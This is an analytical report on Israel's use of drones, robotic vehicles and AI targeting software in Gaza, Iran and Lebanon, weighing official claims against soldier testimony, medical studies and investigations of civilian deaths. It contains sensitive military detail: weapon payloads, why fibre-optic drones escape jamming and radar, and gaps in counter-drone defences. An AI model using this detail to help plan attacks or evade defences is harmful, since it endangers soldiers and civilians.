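The Maoz, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that waits near a target and then crashes into it. It weighs about 3 kg, carries 400 g of explosive and has a range of several hundred metres in a town. According to Calcalist, it can follow a target quietly and then dives at about 70 km/h on command. A person gives the order, though software may do some of the tracking and the final dive. The IDF told Ynetnews that Maoz drones, flown mostly by commandos, had killed more than 100 fighters.

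First-person-view (FPV) drones also crash into their targets, but a pilot wearing video goggles guides them all the way. They "are not autonomous", according to Globes' *IDF issues tender for 5,000 Israeli-made attack drones*, and fall to the ground if the pilot loses control.

Camera drones are easier to fly because they can hover by themselves, and many can return and land automatically. The army armed Autel's EVO with an attachment that soldiers call an "iron ball", which holds a hand grenade and drops it when the operator pushes a button. The EVO costs about $3,000, while the air force's Hermes 450 costs about $2 million, according to +972 Magazine. Soldiers fly the EVO with a joystick and can attack without approval from a strike centre. Autel says it never knowingly sold its drones for the army's use or authorised that use, but importers dispute this, +972 Magazine reported in July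 2025.

Israel has not confirmed that it uses quadcopters with guns. But the technology exists, and NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024) found signs that the army had bought it. Years before the war, the defence ministry gave Israeli journalists a video of soldiers firing the TIKAD drone, whose maker, Duke Robotics, said it was filling orders from Israeli forces. Another company, Smartshooter, published a video in which its Smash Dragon drone locks on to a human-shaped target before it fires. The lock-on is automatic, but a person may already have chosen the target. Smartshooter denies that the Israeli military uses this drone.

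According to Hijazi and Nassar (2026), the human rights group Euro-Med Monitor names two other armed models: the Matrice 600, a converted civilian drone, and the Lanius, a military drone that they describe as "AI-powered". That description leaves open who decides to shoot, because the AI could be steering the drone around walls while a soldier picks the target.

### Bulldozers and troop carriers with nobody inside

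The Panda is a remote-controlled version of the Caterpillar D9, the armoured bulldozer that the army uses to open roads and flatten buildings. The state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries supplies the remote-control kit. The army used the Panda from the first day of the war. It drives at the head of a column, digs up buried bombs and takes much of the enemy's fire.

*Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war* (Eglash, 2025) describes a demonstration near Tel Aviv of a bulldozer steered by someone at a trade fair in Alabama. A developer at the company said that the machine does a full range of tasks "even better than a human". In the field, operators used to sit 3 to 5 km away, but a recent change lets them work from tens of kilometres away, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper still calls the Panda "fully robotic and autonomous", while Eglash reports that people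 operate such vehicles and that only future versions could be autonomous.

The M113 is an American troop carrier that Israel bought in the 1970s. Thousands were in storage because their armour no longer protected the soldiers inside. Engineers fitted some with remote controls and sent them to the front with food and ammunition. Calcalist wrote in August 2024 that only a few of the converted vehicles were in operation. About two years later the army had several hundred, with thousands more M113s waiting for conversion. Soldiers filled some of the converted vehicles with explosives and blew them up beside buildings.

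### "The first robotics war"

Sarig made the claim about tens of thousands of autonomous systems in a speech at a defence technology conference in Tel Aviv. The original statement is the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025), published on 1 December. Newspapers repeated the figure nine months later, when Zamir announced the new branch, and Swan attributes it to the ministry as a whole. The statement doesn't define "autonomous" or break the total down by type.

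Most of the total must be small drones, since the army's converted troop carriers number only in the hundreds, but soldiers fly the best-documented small drones by hand. Early in the war, Ynetnews described a similar collection of machines as "thousands of remote activated weapons systems", which fits the evidence better. No machine publicly identified in Gaza is clearly an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, though some may exist, because much of the arsenal is classified. Sarig's figure makes sense only if "autonomous" is used loosely, to cover any drone that can hold its position or fly home by itself.

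The ministry had reason to choose the more impressive word, because the conference was meant to show Israeli technology to the investors, foreign officials and defence companies attending. Major A., an army officer who oversees robot development, was more cautious in 2026, when he told The Jerusalem Post that "we always have a human operator in the loop, especially when pulling the trigger". Since "always" already includes shooting, "especially" may mean that operators supervise driving and navigation less closely.

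Sarig's other numbers are also difficult to interpret. Breaking Defense reports that Israel had collected data from "tens of thousands of hours" of drone operations and thousands of hours of ground robotics. If 20,000 systems had operated for 50,000 hours, each would have averaged two and a half hours, which is plausible for drones that crash or explode on an early flight. But the Israeli company eyesAtop says its drone-control technology alone has more than half a million hours of combat flight, so the two figures can't both cover all of the army's drone flying. Sarig may have been counting only recorded hours.

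Gaza probably wasn't the first robotics war, either. Ukraine made 2.2 million FPV drones in 2024, according to Globes, or about 6,000 a day. The Israeli army opened its first large tender for such drones in March 2025 and asked for 5,000, less than a day's output in Ukraine. Gaza is more likely to have been the first war with heavy use of unmanned ground vehicles. Andrew Fox, a retired British officer, told Eglash that Israel was probably the first to use remote-controlled combat machinery in an active war zone. That is too broad, since American troops used bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, but sending large numbers of robotic bulldozers and troop carriers into a city seems to have been new.

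### What the army ordered

| Reported | Order or tender | Number | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Remote-control kits for D9 bulldozers | not given | about 100 million shekels ($26 million) in total |
| August 2025 | FPV attack drones from XTEND | 5,000, with an option for 5,000 more | about 3,500 shekels each |
| April 2026 | Tender for FPV attack drones with features such as night vision | 12,000 | 20,000 to 25,000 shekels each |
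| July 2026 | "Digital Bat", a system for controlling swarms of attack drones | several thousand drones planned | not given |

The ministry announced the XTEND order on 20 August 2025. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD to Procure Thousands of Drones from XTEND* (2025) mentions only "thousands" of drones worth "millions of dollars". The exact number and price come from a source cited in Globes' *Xtend to supply Israeli army with 5,000 assault drones*. Each drone can carry 2.5 kg, and the army probably intends to use it only once. XTEND's chief operating officer told The Jerusalem Post that the first delivery would come within two and a half months, or by early November. The Gaza ceasefire had begun by then, so few if any of these drones can have been among the tens of thousands that Sarig counted.

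Competitors complained that the low price ruled out anything but a very simple drone. They also objected that the army's specification required a video transmitter from a Hong Kong company. Supporters answered that the part only sends pictures to the pilot's goggles and that the army would check it for spying functions. The 2026 tender dropped the requirement for the Chinese part and allowed roughly six or seven times the price per drone. Globes' *IDF to issue tender for 12,000 Israeli-made assault drones* gives the total as 30 million shekels, but 12,000 drones at the new prices would cost 240 to 300 million, so the newspaper probably left out a zero. Pilots will still fly these drones by hand.

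Digital Bat is a more ambitious project for drone swarms. The drones in a swarm share information and divide up a task, so one person can direct the group instead of flying each drone. In July 2026 the ministry chose two Israeli startups for the control system. NEWSru.co.il reported that Kela would combine data from military and commercial sources on one screen, and eyesAtop would supply the software for directing the drones. According to the site, infantry brigades already use eyesAtop's technology widely.

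Calcalist describes the planned drones as relatively cheap and able to operate autonomously, including in swarms. Weeks after naming the winners, the ministry reopened the tender and added a subsidiary of the drone company Ondas. According to Israel National News' *Israel unveils plans for next generation of attack drones* (2026), Ondas says it will develop a low-cost attack drone with "autonomous capabilities" for frontline units under a contract worth several million shekels. Neither description makes clear whether the drones will choose targets or only fly themselves to a target that an operator has marked.

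It's also unclear how far the army used swarms in Gaza. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* reports an earlier purchase, worth about $40 million, of equipment for units the ministry calls "Seek & Strike swarms". A unit could have that name whether its drones divide the work among themselves or each have a pilot. An executive at a company that supplies control systems told The Jerusalem Post in 2026 that swarms were "the next generation" for ground robots. By then, the army had tested small robots and unmanned bulldozers together.

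### Soldiers' lives and the shortage of troops

According to IDF figures in *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* (Greenberg, 2025), the war had killed 891 Israeli soldiers and injured about 5,570 by 2 January 2025. Hamas killed more than 300 of the 891 on 7 October, but most died in the fighting that followed. Israel had also called up about 360,000 reservists, a third of whom had served for more than 150 days. Officials hoped that AI and autonomy would reduce casualties and the number of people the army needed.

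The argument that unmanned vehicles reduce military casualties is strongest for the bulldozers. An Israeli security source told Reuters (2026) that Hamas attacked D9s heavily and killed or injured soldiers in them. When a rocket hits an unmanned D9, the army loses a machine but no crew. The same reasoning applies to a robot that enters a tunnel ahead of the troops. Roboteam, which makes the MTGR, uses this argument to sell its products, and the headline of Schweiger (2025), *'When our robot takes a bullet, it saves a soldier's life'*, is a quotation to that effect.

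None of these accounts estimates how many soldiers the machines have saved, and counting destroyed robots would overstate the number. A security official told Calcalist that there were tasks commanders "would have thought ten times" about because of the danger, and that they could now send a machine. For example, if commanders would once have sent crews on 20 such missions and now send robots on 100, and Hamas destroys ten robots, the army has saved perhaps two crews rather than ten, because 80 of the missions would not have taken place without robots. Zamir seems to expect more missions as well. Swan quotes him as saying that unmanned systems will "increase operational activity on the battlefield and save human lives".

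The machines have probably done less to ease the shortage of troops. A remotely driven bulldozer still needs a driver, and Ynetnews reports that dedicated staff operate the unmanned troop carriers. FPV pilots can need months of training, though XTEND says its system cuts this to a few hours. Remote control lets the army use people who couldn't serve at the front. But it reduces the number of troops needed by much only if one operator can run several machines, which is why the army wants swarms. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, told Eglash that a border wall which "may cost $1 billion" had not stopped Hamas on 7 October because too few people were patrolling it.

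Some defenders argue that the machines also protect civilians. Liran Antebi of the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv told Calcalist that Israel invests in them partly for that reason. The argument is reasonable in principle, because a frightened soldier at a doorway may shoot at any movement, while a drone operator several streets away can wait and look again. Whether operators in Gaza did wait depended on their orders, some of which soldiers have described.

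### Grenades dropped on people who came back

The most detailed testimony about armed drones comes from seven soldiers and officers interviewed for +972 and Local Call in *‘Like a video game’* (Abraham, 2025). They said that most companies in Gaza were using Autel drones to drop grenades, often on unarmed people in areas that the army had ordered them to leave. The boundaries of these areas were not marked on the ground. Two of the soldiers used versions of the phrase "learning through blood" to describe the idea that Palestinians would stay away after seeing others killed.

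One soldier, S., coordinated drone attacks in Rafah for a battalion that spent nearly 100 days there. He said the battalion killed about one person a day in its area and its soldiers never fired warning shots. Apart from one man with a knife and one encounter with armed fighters, he said, all of the dead were unarmed. S. also described troops dropping a grenade on a boy who had entered the forbidden zone, and trying to kill a child on a bicycle. An officer who served near Khan Younis said a main aim of such attacks was to empty neighbourhoods or keep them empty.

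This evidence is stronger than most testimony about the war because part of it is in writing. Abraham saw the battalion commander's daily reports, which recorded dozens of drone strikes and listed every dead Palestinian as a "terrorist". The reports confirm the attacks but contradict S. on who the victims were. S. said the bodies lay too far away for soldiers to collect, so the battalion could rarely have checked who the dead were. If other units reported deaths in the same way, the IDF's count of dead fighters, which stood at 22,000 shortly before the ceasefire, could be much too high.

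Seven people are too few to represent the whole army, and some may have served in unusually harsh units. But they served in different parts of Gaza and described similar practices. If their account is right, these attacks broke the rule of distinction, because a person doesn't become a fighter by crossing an unmarked line on the way home. The soldiers saw their targets on a screen and pressed the button themselves, so autonomy played no part in the attacks.

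### Shootings by armed quadcopters

In 2024, NPR collected accounts of drones with guns from more than a dozen witnesses. Adeeb Shaqfa said that he and his son Saher were walking in Rafah on a quiet afternoon that May when a drone shot Saher, then fired at everyone who tried to help. In northern Gaza, several witnesses described drones shooting at people digging relatives out of a bombed building. Nizam Mamode, a British surgeon who had worked at Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis, told a parliamentary committee in London that he had operated "day after day after day" on children who described such attacks.

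Witnesses can be wrong about where a bullet came from. Scouting drones were overhead so often that someone might hear a rotor and a shot and assume the drone had fired, even if the shot came from a soldier on a roof. Syed, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal Precision Without Accountability*, looked for physical evidence to determine whether drones had fired. Syed, an American emergency doctor, documented 18 children with gunshot wounds whom she treated in August and September 2024. The people who brought them in blamed quadcopters in 90% of the cases, or about 16 of the 18.

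The study examines five of these children. It identifies the bullets as 5.56 mm NATO rounds, which Israeli soldiers use and which differ from the standard ammunition for Hamas's rifles. In three of the children, scans showed that the bullet had entered from above at an angle of roughly 30 to 60 degrees. A sniper on the roof of a 15-metre building could shoot someone at an angle of at least 30 degrees only if the person was within about 26 metres of the wall, whereas a drone could do so almost anywhere.

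The angles suggest drone fire, but there are other possible explanations. If the child was bending down or lying on the ground rather than upright, a shot fired at street level could have caused such a wound. The calibre points to Israeli weapons but not specifically to a drone, because infantry rifles fire the same round. In all three scans the bullet had stayed in the body, which can happen when a bullet has lost speed. A stray round fired from far away would also be slow and would fall steeply. Syed and colleagues reply that stray bullets would not produce so many single wounds to the head, neck and chest. On some days, at least seven children with head wounds arrived within hours from an area where, they write, the IDF had no ground troops.

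The researchers also interviewed Anthony Aguilar, a retired American special forces officer who guarded aid sites in Gaza in 2025. Aguilar reported regularly seeing the IDF with two Israeli-made drone models, one of which can carry a rifle. He said soldiers flew them over crowds waiting for food, sometimes with weapons and sometimes with loudspeakers or pepper spray. His account, the other witness accounts and the earlier purchases make it likely that the army used drones with guns. How often it did so is unknown, as the researchers acknowledge.

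The IDF told NPR that it was unaware of the shooting of Saher Shaqfa and that such an act would not fit its directives. It called the claim that it fires indiscriminately at children and other civilians "completely baseless". It did not answer repeated questions about whether it uses sniper drones. Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, Danny Danon, also declined to discuss them, but said that sophisticated weapons help Israel minimise civilian casualties.

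Syed and colleagues partly agree with Danon about the technology. They write that a drone with a good camera and a single-shot weapon should let a soldier identify a target with little error and harm few bystanders. They therefore blame the way the IDF uses the drones. One to three soldiers launch them, usually from 1 to 5 km away, without the control centre that supervises larger drones. A better camera would make mistakes less likely, but it wouldn't protect someone the soldier intends to shoot.

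### Explosive vehicles in Gaza City

Photographs of two wrecked M113s in Shujaiya, in eastern Gaza City, were one of the first signs that the army was using the vehicles as bombs. In July, Tollast (2024) asked in *Israeli vehicles wrecked in Gaza may have been remote-controlled bombs* why the army would send such obsolete vehicles into a major operation. By December people in Tel Aviv could feel the blasts, and Ynetnews' *How IDF uses explosive-laden APCs to clear booby-trapped areas in Gaza* explained that the army was using the vehicles to clear booby traps before troops went in. The method was standard by June 2025, and officers reported that its use had tripled by September, according to The Jerusalem Post.

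In September, Israeli forces pushed towards the centre of Gaza City. Reuters investigated two of the city's districts, Tel al-Hawa and Sabra. Three military experts estimated that each vehicle carried 1 to 3 tonnes of explosives, and two of them said the blast could approach that of the Mark 84, a 2,000-pound bomb that is among the largest Israel drops from aircraft. Such a blast could bring down a building of several storeys. Satellite images show that about 650 buildings in and around the two districts disappeared between 1 September and 11 October, or about 16 a day.

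It is uncertain how many of the buildings the vehicles destroyed, because the army was also using air strikes and bulldozers. Reuters confirmed wreckage from exploded carriers at only two sites. Gaza's civil defence agency, which works under the Hamas-run government, reported hundreds of explosions across the city from August onwards, and as many as 20 a day. The IDF did not answer a question about the number.

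Most but not all residents had left after Israeli warnings. Hesham Badawi said he received no warning before an explosion destroyed his family's five-storey home on 14 September, and that relatives escaped "by a miracle". The blast left 42 people homeless. Reuters found the remains of a carrier there but could not establish the army's target. The IDF did not respond to questions about the case.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu explained the explosions that August by saying that Hamas had put explosive devices in "just about every single building" in the evacuated areas and that the vehicles set them off. Hamas denies booby-trapping buildings and says it could not have done so on that scale. The Jerusalem Post points to army footage of second explosions after Israeli strikes and attributes them to munitions stored inside. Such footage can justify destroying a particular building, but not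 the 649 others. The IDF did not give Reuters evidence for individual buildings. It said it used "engineering equipment" only for essential operational purposes and that it reviews targets before attacking them.

Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territories, said that the possibility of some booby traps could not justify mass destruction, and that demolition without military necessity could be a war crime. The Israeli military historian Danny Orbach considers the demolitions necessary because of the tunnels and traps. They disagree mainly about how much danger the army must accept. Soldiers can search a building before they destroy it, but some may die doing so, and an army that puts its own soldiers' safety first will prefer to demolish the whole street.

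Unmanned vehicles made that choice easier because nobody had to drive the charge to the wall, although the vehicles contain little or no AI. They also replaced weapons that Israel was short of. A security source told Reuters that the army used more of them after the United States paused deliveries of Mark 84 bombs over concerns about their use in residential areas. After the pause, the army sent vehicles carrying charges of comparable power into residential streets.

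## The wars with Iran and Hezbollah

In Gaza, the army's drones and robots worked within a few kilometres of their operators, against an enemy with almost no air defences. Iran is about 1,000 km from Israel at the nearest point, and Tehran is about 1,600 km from Tel Aviv. Iran had radars, anti-aircraft missiles and jammers, and it could fire ballistic missiles and attack drones at Israeli cities. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), a study based on open sources, lists Iran's distance and size among the air force's main problems. Hezbollah is just across the border, but by 2026 it was building attack drones that Israeli jammers could not stop.

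The IDF needed different things from its software in Iran than in Gaza, where it had looked for tens of thousands of fighters, many of whom it couldn't name. In Iran it looked mainly for senior officials whose names it knew and for missile launchers that drive away after firing. It also had to coordinate hundreds of aircraft over long distances and warn its own people of incoming fire.

### June 2025: drones launched from inside Iran

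Just after midnight on 13 June 2025, small explosive drones hit Iranian air-defence radars and communications sites. Israeli commandos had reportedly hidden the drones in Iran months earlier. Minutes later, more than 200 fighter aircraft attacked over 100 nuclear and military targets, according to *Ungentlemanly Robots*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The fullest account of the preparations comes from AP, which interviewed ten current and former Israeli officials but couldn't verify all their claims. Euronews' version, *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), cites a former intelligence officer who said that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had brought the drones in by vehicle. Sima Shine, a former Mossad head of research, said the agents had placed weapons near anti-aircraft missile sites. Israeli planners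 told ProPublica that truck drivers had unknowingly smuggled in tons of equipment. Iran's police chief partly confirmed these accounts, saying on state television that the authorities had found several vehicles carrying small drones.

The best-known Israeli drone attack of the war was only partly the military's achievement, because the IDF worked on it for at least three years with the Mossad, which is a separate organization. The attack is also weak evidence of autonomy. A radar station doesn't move, so someone can enter its coordinates in advance and the drone can fly to them without choosing a target.

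### What officials said about AI

There is much less evidence about AI in June 2025. One intelligence officer who helped to select targets told AP that, from October 2024, the latest AI helped Israelis sift quickly through large amounts of data. The officer said that possible targets were sorted into leadership, military, civilian and infrastructure, and were chosen if they threatened Israel, for example through deep association with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The officer's own task was to compile a list of generals, including where they worked and spent their free time. Another official said that the Mossad also relied on spies to identify nuclear scientists and members of the Guard.

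According to this account, AI searched the material and people decided whom to attack. AP doesn't report whether the software also suggested or ranked names. The officer's test is looser than the legal one because, although members of the Guard belong to Iran's armed forces, a civilian can be "deeply associated" with the Guard without losing protection from attack.

Officials' accounts of particular strikes also call for some caution. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), a former senior officer said that Israel had redirected missiles in flight as Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, moved from an office to a nearby apartment. AP reported that the head of the Guard's missile programme, apparently the same man, died with at least seven others in an underground bunker. At least one account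 must be wrong or incomplete.

### The larger drones over Iran

The air force also sent its large drones from Israel to Iran for the first time. Colonel K., who headed its drone branch until August 2026, told Ynet that "we built it within just a few months." The drones can't refuel in the air, so every hour of the journey leaves them less time to look for a target.

According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025), Israeli drones flew thousands of hours and carried out more than 500 "strikes and interdictions" in Iran. CTech's *We brought Gaza to Iran* reports that they prevented dozens of missile launches, using munitions that cost far less than the interceptors Israel would otherwise have fired. The Jerusalem Post later wrote that the drones had made about half of all the air attacks on Iran.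 This is probably a misreading of the ministry's 50% figure, which was the drones' share of all IDF strikes in the June war and the war since October 2023 combined.

Photographs of wreckage show that Iran brought down or otherwise caused the loss of several Israeli drones, although CTech describes them as operating freely in Iranian airspace, as they did over Gaza. Defence Blog's *Israel lost at least eight drones in Iran* identifies Hermes, Heron and Eitan aircraft among the losses. During the 2026 war, IDF officials told The Times of Israel that they had lost more than a dozen drones but fewer than 20. They considered such losses acceptable if the drones prevented missile attacks on Israel, and sent cheaper drones on the riskier strikes, expecting Iran to shoot them down. Iran had not shot down any Israeli fighter jets at that point.

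Colonel K. insisted that an operator at the other end "has to make a decision", and the air force has changed its Hebrew term from "unmanned aerial vehicle" to "remotely piloted aircraft". She also told The Jerusalem Post that the drones can fly where an enemy jams GPS, but that ability only helps with navigation. An operator in Israel is more likely to lose contact with a drone over Tehran than with one over Gaza City, so long-range missions give the air force a stronger reason to want aircraft that can continue a mission without an operator.

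### 2026: the search for Iran's leaders

When the United States and Israel planned the war that began on 28 February 2026, they agreed that Israel would target Iran's leaders. Israel's first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. By late March, the Israeli military put the number of other senior officials killed at more than 250.

Unnamed Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform searched data from Iran for clues to the leaders' lives and movements. Unit 8200 and the Mossad had obtained that data by recruiting insiders and breaking into street cameras, payment platforms and the hubs through which Iran routes its internet traffic. The officials called the platform one of the most consequential espionage advances of the past decade. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who used to serve in Unit 8200, said it let Israel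 use data that "was previously impossible to process".

It is difficult to separate the platform's contribution to the strike on Khamenei from other factors. For much of the previous year, Israeli intelligence had monitored his meetings with his closest advisers, which an official said took place almost every week. When Israel learned that the advisers had moved a meeting from the evening of 28 February to the morning, it changed the time of the attack. The article doesn't attribute that discovery to AI. The officials also partly credited Iranian carelessness. Khamenei and his commanders met above ground in central Tehran even though talks had broken off and American forces had assembled nearby.

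Intelligence of this kind can also be wrong. In early March Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to discuss the succession, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official later said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill them. Even when the location is right, a strike can kill other people there. The attack on Khamenei's residence reportedly also killed the wife and daughter of his son Mojtaba.

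Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment worries that Israel has turned assassination from an occasional necessity into a strategy. He and other experts also see a tendency to widen the group of people it may target. Searches that take little effort could encourage this widening, as the Gospel may have done in Gaza. All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war* reports that AI-driven data also supported strikes on the Basij, a pro-government militia whose members are far more numerous and less important than Khamenei's advisers.

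### Planning the strikes and finding launchers

Officers have been more open about the software that coordinates attacks. Colonel Rotem Bashi commands Matzpen, the unit that writes the General Staff's command systems, and described several of them in Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*. Unnamed senior officials described others in Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* and CTech's *From drones to warnings*.

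| System | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Loham (or LOCHEM) | Matches the target bank with aircraft, bombs and fuel, and plans waves of strikes |
| Gantt-IT | Keeps timetables, so that aircraft don't bomb a place where Israeli troops are |
| Tashan | Finds missile launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fire |
| Rom | Detects, classifies and tracks hostile drones, and alerts troops and the air force |
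| Genie | Answers questions about orders and missions, and summarises classified documents |
| National Message | Predicts where missiles and debris will fall, to narrow public warnings |

Loham entered service in June 2025. According to All Israel News, Bashi said it cut the time needed to gather data for operational decisions from days to hours, and sometimes to minutes. In the sequence Bashi described, intelligence officers find a target, then planning starts, and approval comes after the planning, so Loham resembles Fire Factory more than it resembles the Gospel.

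Tashan comes closer to choosing targets. A launch is a good clue, because it is visible and civilian lorries don't fire missiles. Finding a launcher before it fires is harder. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* describes SkEye, a camera system on the Hermes 900 drone that watches up to 80 square kilometres and automatically detects events such as launch preparations. Shuki Yehuda, an executive at Elbit, which makes and sells SkEye, said that an operator is told "Here's the truck. Decide whether to strike it", all in under a minute. He gave no error rate. If such a system filmed 50,000 ordinary lorries and ten launchers over several weeks and wrongly flagged only one lorry in 1,000 as a launcher, it would produce 50 false alarms, five times the number of real launchers. An operator would have less than a minute to tell a false alarm from a real launcher.

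The IDF has also begun to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, in systems that it won't identify. Ynet reports that Genie, which began as an office aid, now advises commanders on how to manage combat. The senior official quoted by CTech said that the IDF doesn't let AI make autonomous decisions, particularly about life and death. The IDF gave a similar assurance about the Gospel.

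Officials say that strikes on this scale would have been impossible without such tools. Ynet gives a dubious measure of that scale, more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, without making clear whose targets they were. Israel's own total for Iran was just over 4,000 targets before the ceasefire of 8 April, compared with more than 13,000 for American forces, according to Rudaw. Ynet's figure must therefore include American strikes or count something other than targets in Iran.

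The 4,000 targets over 40 days average about 100 a day, less than a quarter of the rate in Gaza in autumn 2023. The comparison is slightly unfair as a measure of the software, because a strike on Iran takes hours of flying and must be coordinated with escorts and American aircraft. The officials' claim is plausible if it refers to coordination, but it would be misleading as a claim that AI produced a record number of targets.

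### The American system, Maven

The United States ran its own campaign, Operation Epic Fury, with its own software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Klare also discusses the bombing of a school in Minab on 28 February, which killed over 170 people, most of them students. According to The New York Times, an American investigation found the United States responsible.

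Maven's record and the deaths in Minab are not evidence of how the IDF chose its targets. Maven is an American targeting program, but it is easy to confuse with Israeli systems because the two militaries shared so much data. Matzpen wrote software that connected Israeli command systems to American ones, and an American drone's sighting could go straight to an Israeli pilot, but this doesn't mean the IDF used Maven.

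### AI and drones in Lebanon

According to AP, the Israeli military used AI to sift intelligence and intercepted communications in the fighting with Hezbollah that began in 2023, as well as in Gaza. In 2024 Israel killed much of Hezbollah's leadership. Annahar's *When algorithms decide who dies* treats those killings as an extension of the pattern with Lavender. The parallel is loose, because Lavender was reportedly meant to find unknown junior fighters, whereas Israeli intelligence had followed many of Hezbollah's leaders by name for years.

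Phone data may have played a larger role in targeting less prominent people. Bulos's *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* connects such data with deaths in Lebanon and opens with Ahmad Turmus, who saw an Israeli drone overhead every time he looked up. But a drone can follow a phone even if no AI selected the phone's owner, so constant surveillance alone doesn't show how someone became a target.

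The surveillance continued after the November 2024 ceasefire. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes constant buzzing over southern towns and television signals that vanish when a drone is near. Israel had largely replaced leaflets with drones that carry loudspeakers, a simple technology that can single out a person in front of his neighbours. One drone accused Tareq Mazraani, an engineer working on reconstruction, of collaborating with Hezbollah, which he denied, and warned others not to work with him. Carnegie sees this as part of an apparent policy to keep more than 100,000 people from returning to the border area.

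When war resumed in March 2026, Israel described its attacks on Beirut as precise. New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* found damage ranging from one destroyed room to flattened residential buildings. The strike that destroyed only one room shows that the air force could limit the damage. As with the strikes on homes in Gaza, better software for locating people would not have saved the neighbours in the flattened buildings.

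Some of the AI used in Lebanon protected Israeli troops. Bashi told Ynet that a warning of an anti-tank missile had reached a soldier within two seconds and saved several others. The IDF credits its warning systems with saving lives in at least two incidents. The systems alert only the unit under threat, which matters because soldiers soon ignore an alarm that sounds for everyone.

### Hezbollah's fibre-optic drones

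Hezbollah joined the 2026 war on 2 March. Later that month it released its first video of a fibre-optic drone hitting an Israeli tank, according to *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026). These are first-person-view drones like those the IDF flies, but a thin glass cable connects each to its pilot. Hezbollah seems to build them locally from civilian electronics and 3D-printed parts.

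A military expert close to Hezbollah estimated that each drone costs $300 to $400. An Israeli research centre gives the same range, perhaps from the same source. If the estimate is right, Hezbollah pays less than half of what the IDF paid for its cheapest drones of this type.

Hezbollah had also lost its main smuggling route when the Assad government fell in Syria in December 2024. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks this loss helped persuade Hezbollah to prioritize cheap, precise weapons over rebuilding its rocket stockpile. The institute also says Hezbollah wanted to cause as many Israeli casualties as possible to weaken public support for the campaign in Lebanon.

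On 17 June a Hezbollah drone wounded four soldiers of the Givati brigade, and another drone then hit the crew evacuating them and wounded a fifth (Baruch 2026, *Five soldiers wounded, one severely, in Hezbollah drone attack*). In mid-August a drone seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers on the Ali Taher ridge at 2:30 a.m. They were with a force from Yahalom, the unit that had led the use of robots in Gaza's tunnels.

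By then Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones since the beginning of March, or about three a week, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026). That count does not show how many drones hit their targets. The fibre-optic drones had been Hezbollah's main weapon against Israeli troops since an earlier ceasefire in mid-April.

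### Why small drones are hard to stop

In June 2025 Israel intercepted more than 99% of Iran's drones, according to the defence ministry. Those drones had to fly a long way, and an attack drone travelling at 180 km/h needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 km, which gives radars and aircraft many chances to find it. A small drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, and a soldier who first hears it at 200 metres has about seven seconds before it arrives.

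Radar often gives little more warning. A small plastic drone reflects about as much of the signal as a bird does, and hills hide it when it flies low. Radar operators also filter out slow objects, because otherwise birds and passing cars would fill the screen. They can relax the filter, but then they need software like Rom to tell drones from birds.

Armies can also find ordinary drones by listening for the radio link between drone and pilot. They can then jam the link or trace the pilot. A fibre-optic drone sends its video and receives its orders as light through its cable, so it gives off no control signal to detect or jam. It can also fly behind a hill that would block a radio signal. Its weak point is the cable, which an inexperienced pilot can easily damage.

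This leaves mostly physical defences, such as nets, gunfire, interceptor drones and spinning cables. Listening devices can give some warning. Israel has tried more than 100 countermeasures, according to Crissy's headline. After the August attack, the IDF also killed two Hezbollah commanders and said one had been involved in drone launches. The air force hopes to have lasers on helicopters within two years (Shahaf, 2026, *'This isn’t science fiction'*). An Iron Dome missile, often priced at about $50,000, would cost more than 100 times as much as the drone, even if it could hit one flying so low and close.

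Israel had plenty of notice, because Ukrainian and Russian troops were already using such drones in large numbers. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, told Stracquadanio that he found it "rather surprising" that Israel had not fully prepared for them. Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) calls the result a dangerous gap in Israel's defences.

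Israel had done some work on countering small drones. In October 2024 it held a first series of trials of drone interception, on the orders of Zamir, who was then at the defence ministry, Israel National News reports. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Completes Extensive Testing of Advanced Counter-Drone Technologies* describes a later round that included a drone that catches others in a net. Israel was still testing solutions in November 2026, when it held a joint trial of 20 systems with the United States.

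### The corps against low-altitude drones

In October 2026 the Israeli news site Walla reported that the commander of the ground forces, Major General Nadav Lotan, was forming a corps to defend against low-flying drones. According to the Jerusalem Post's *New IDF corps to be established to counter low-altitude drone threats*, the corps will start with five infantry battalions that already guard the borders with Egypt and Jordan and the barrier in the West Bank. A sixth will probably be the tactical air defence battalion that the IDF created during the war. The ground forces will supply more instructors and set up a drone school for defensive missions.

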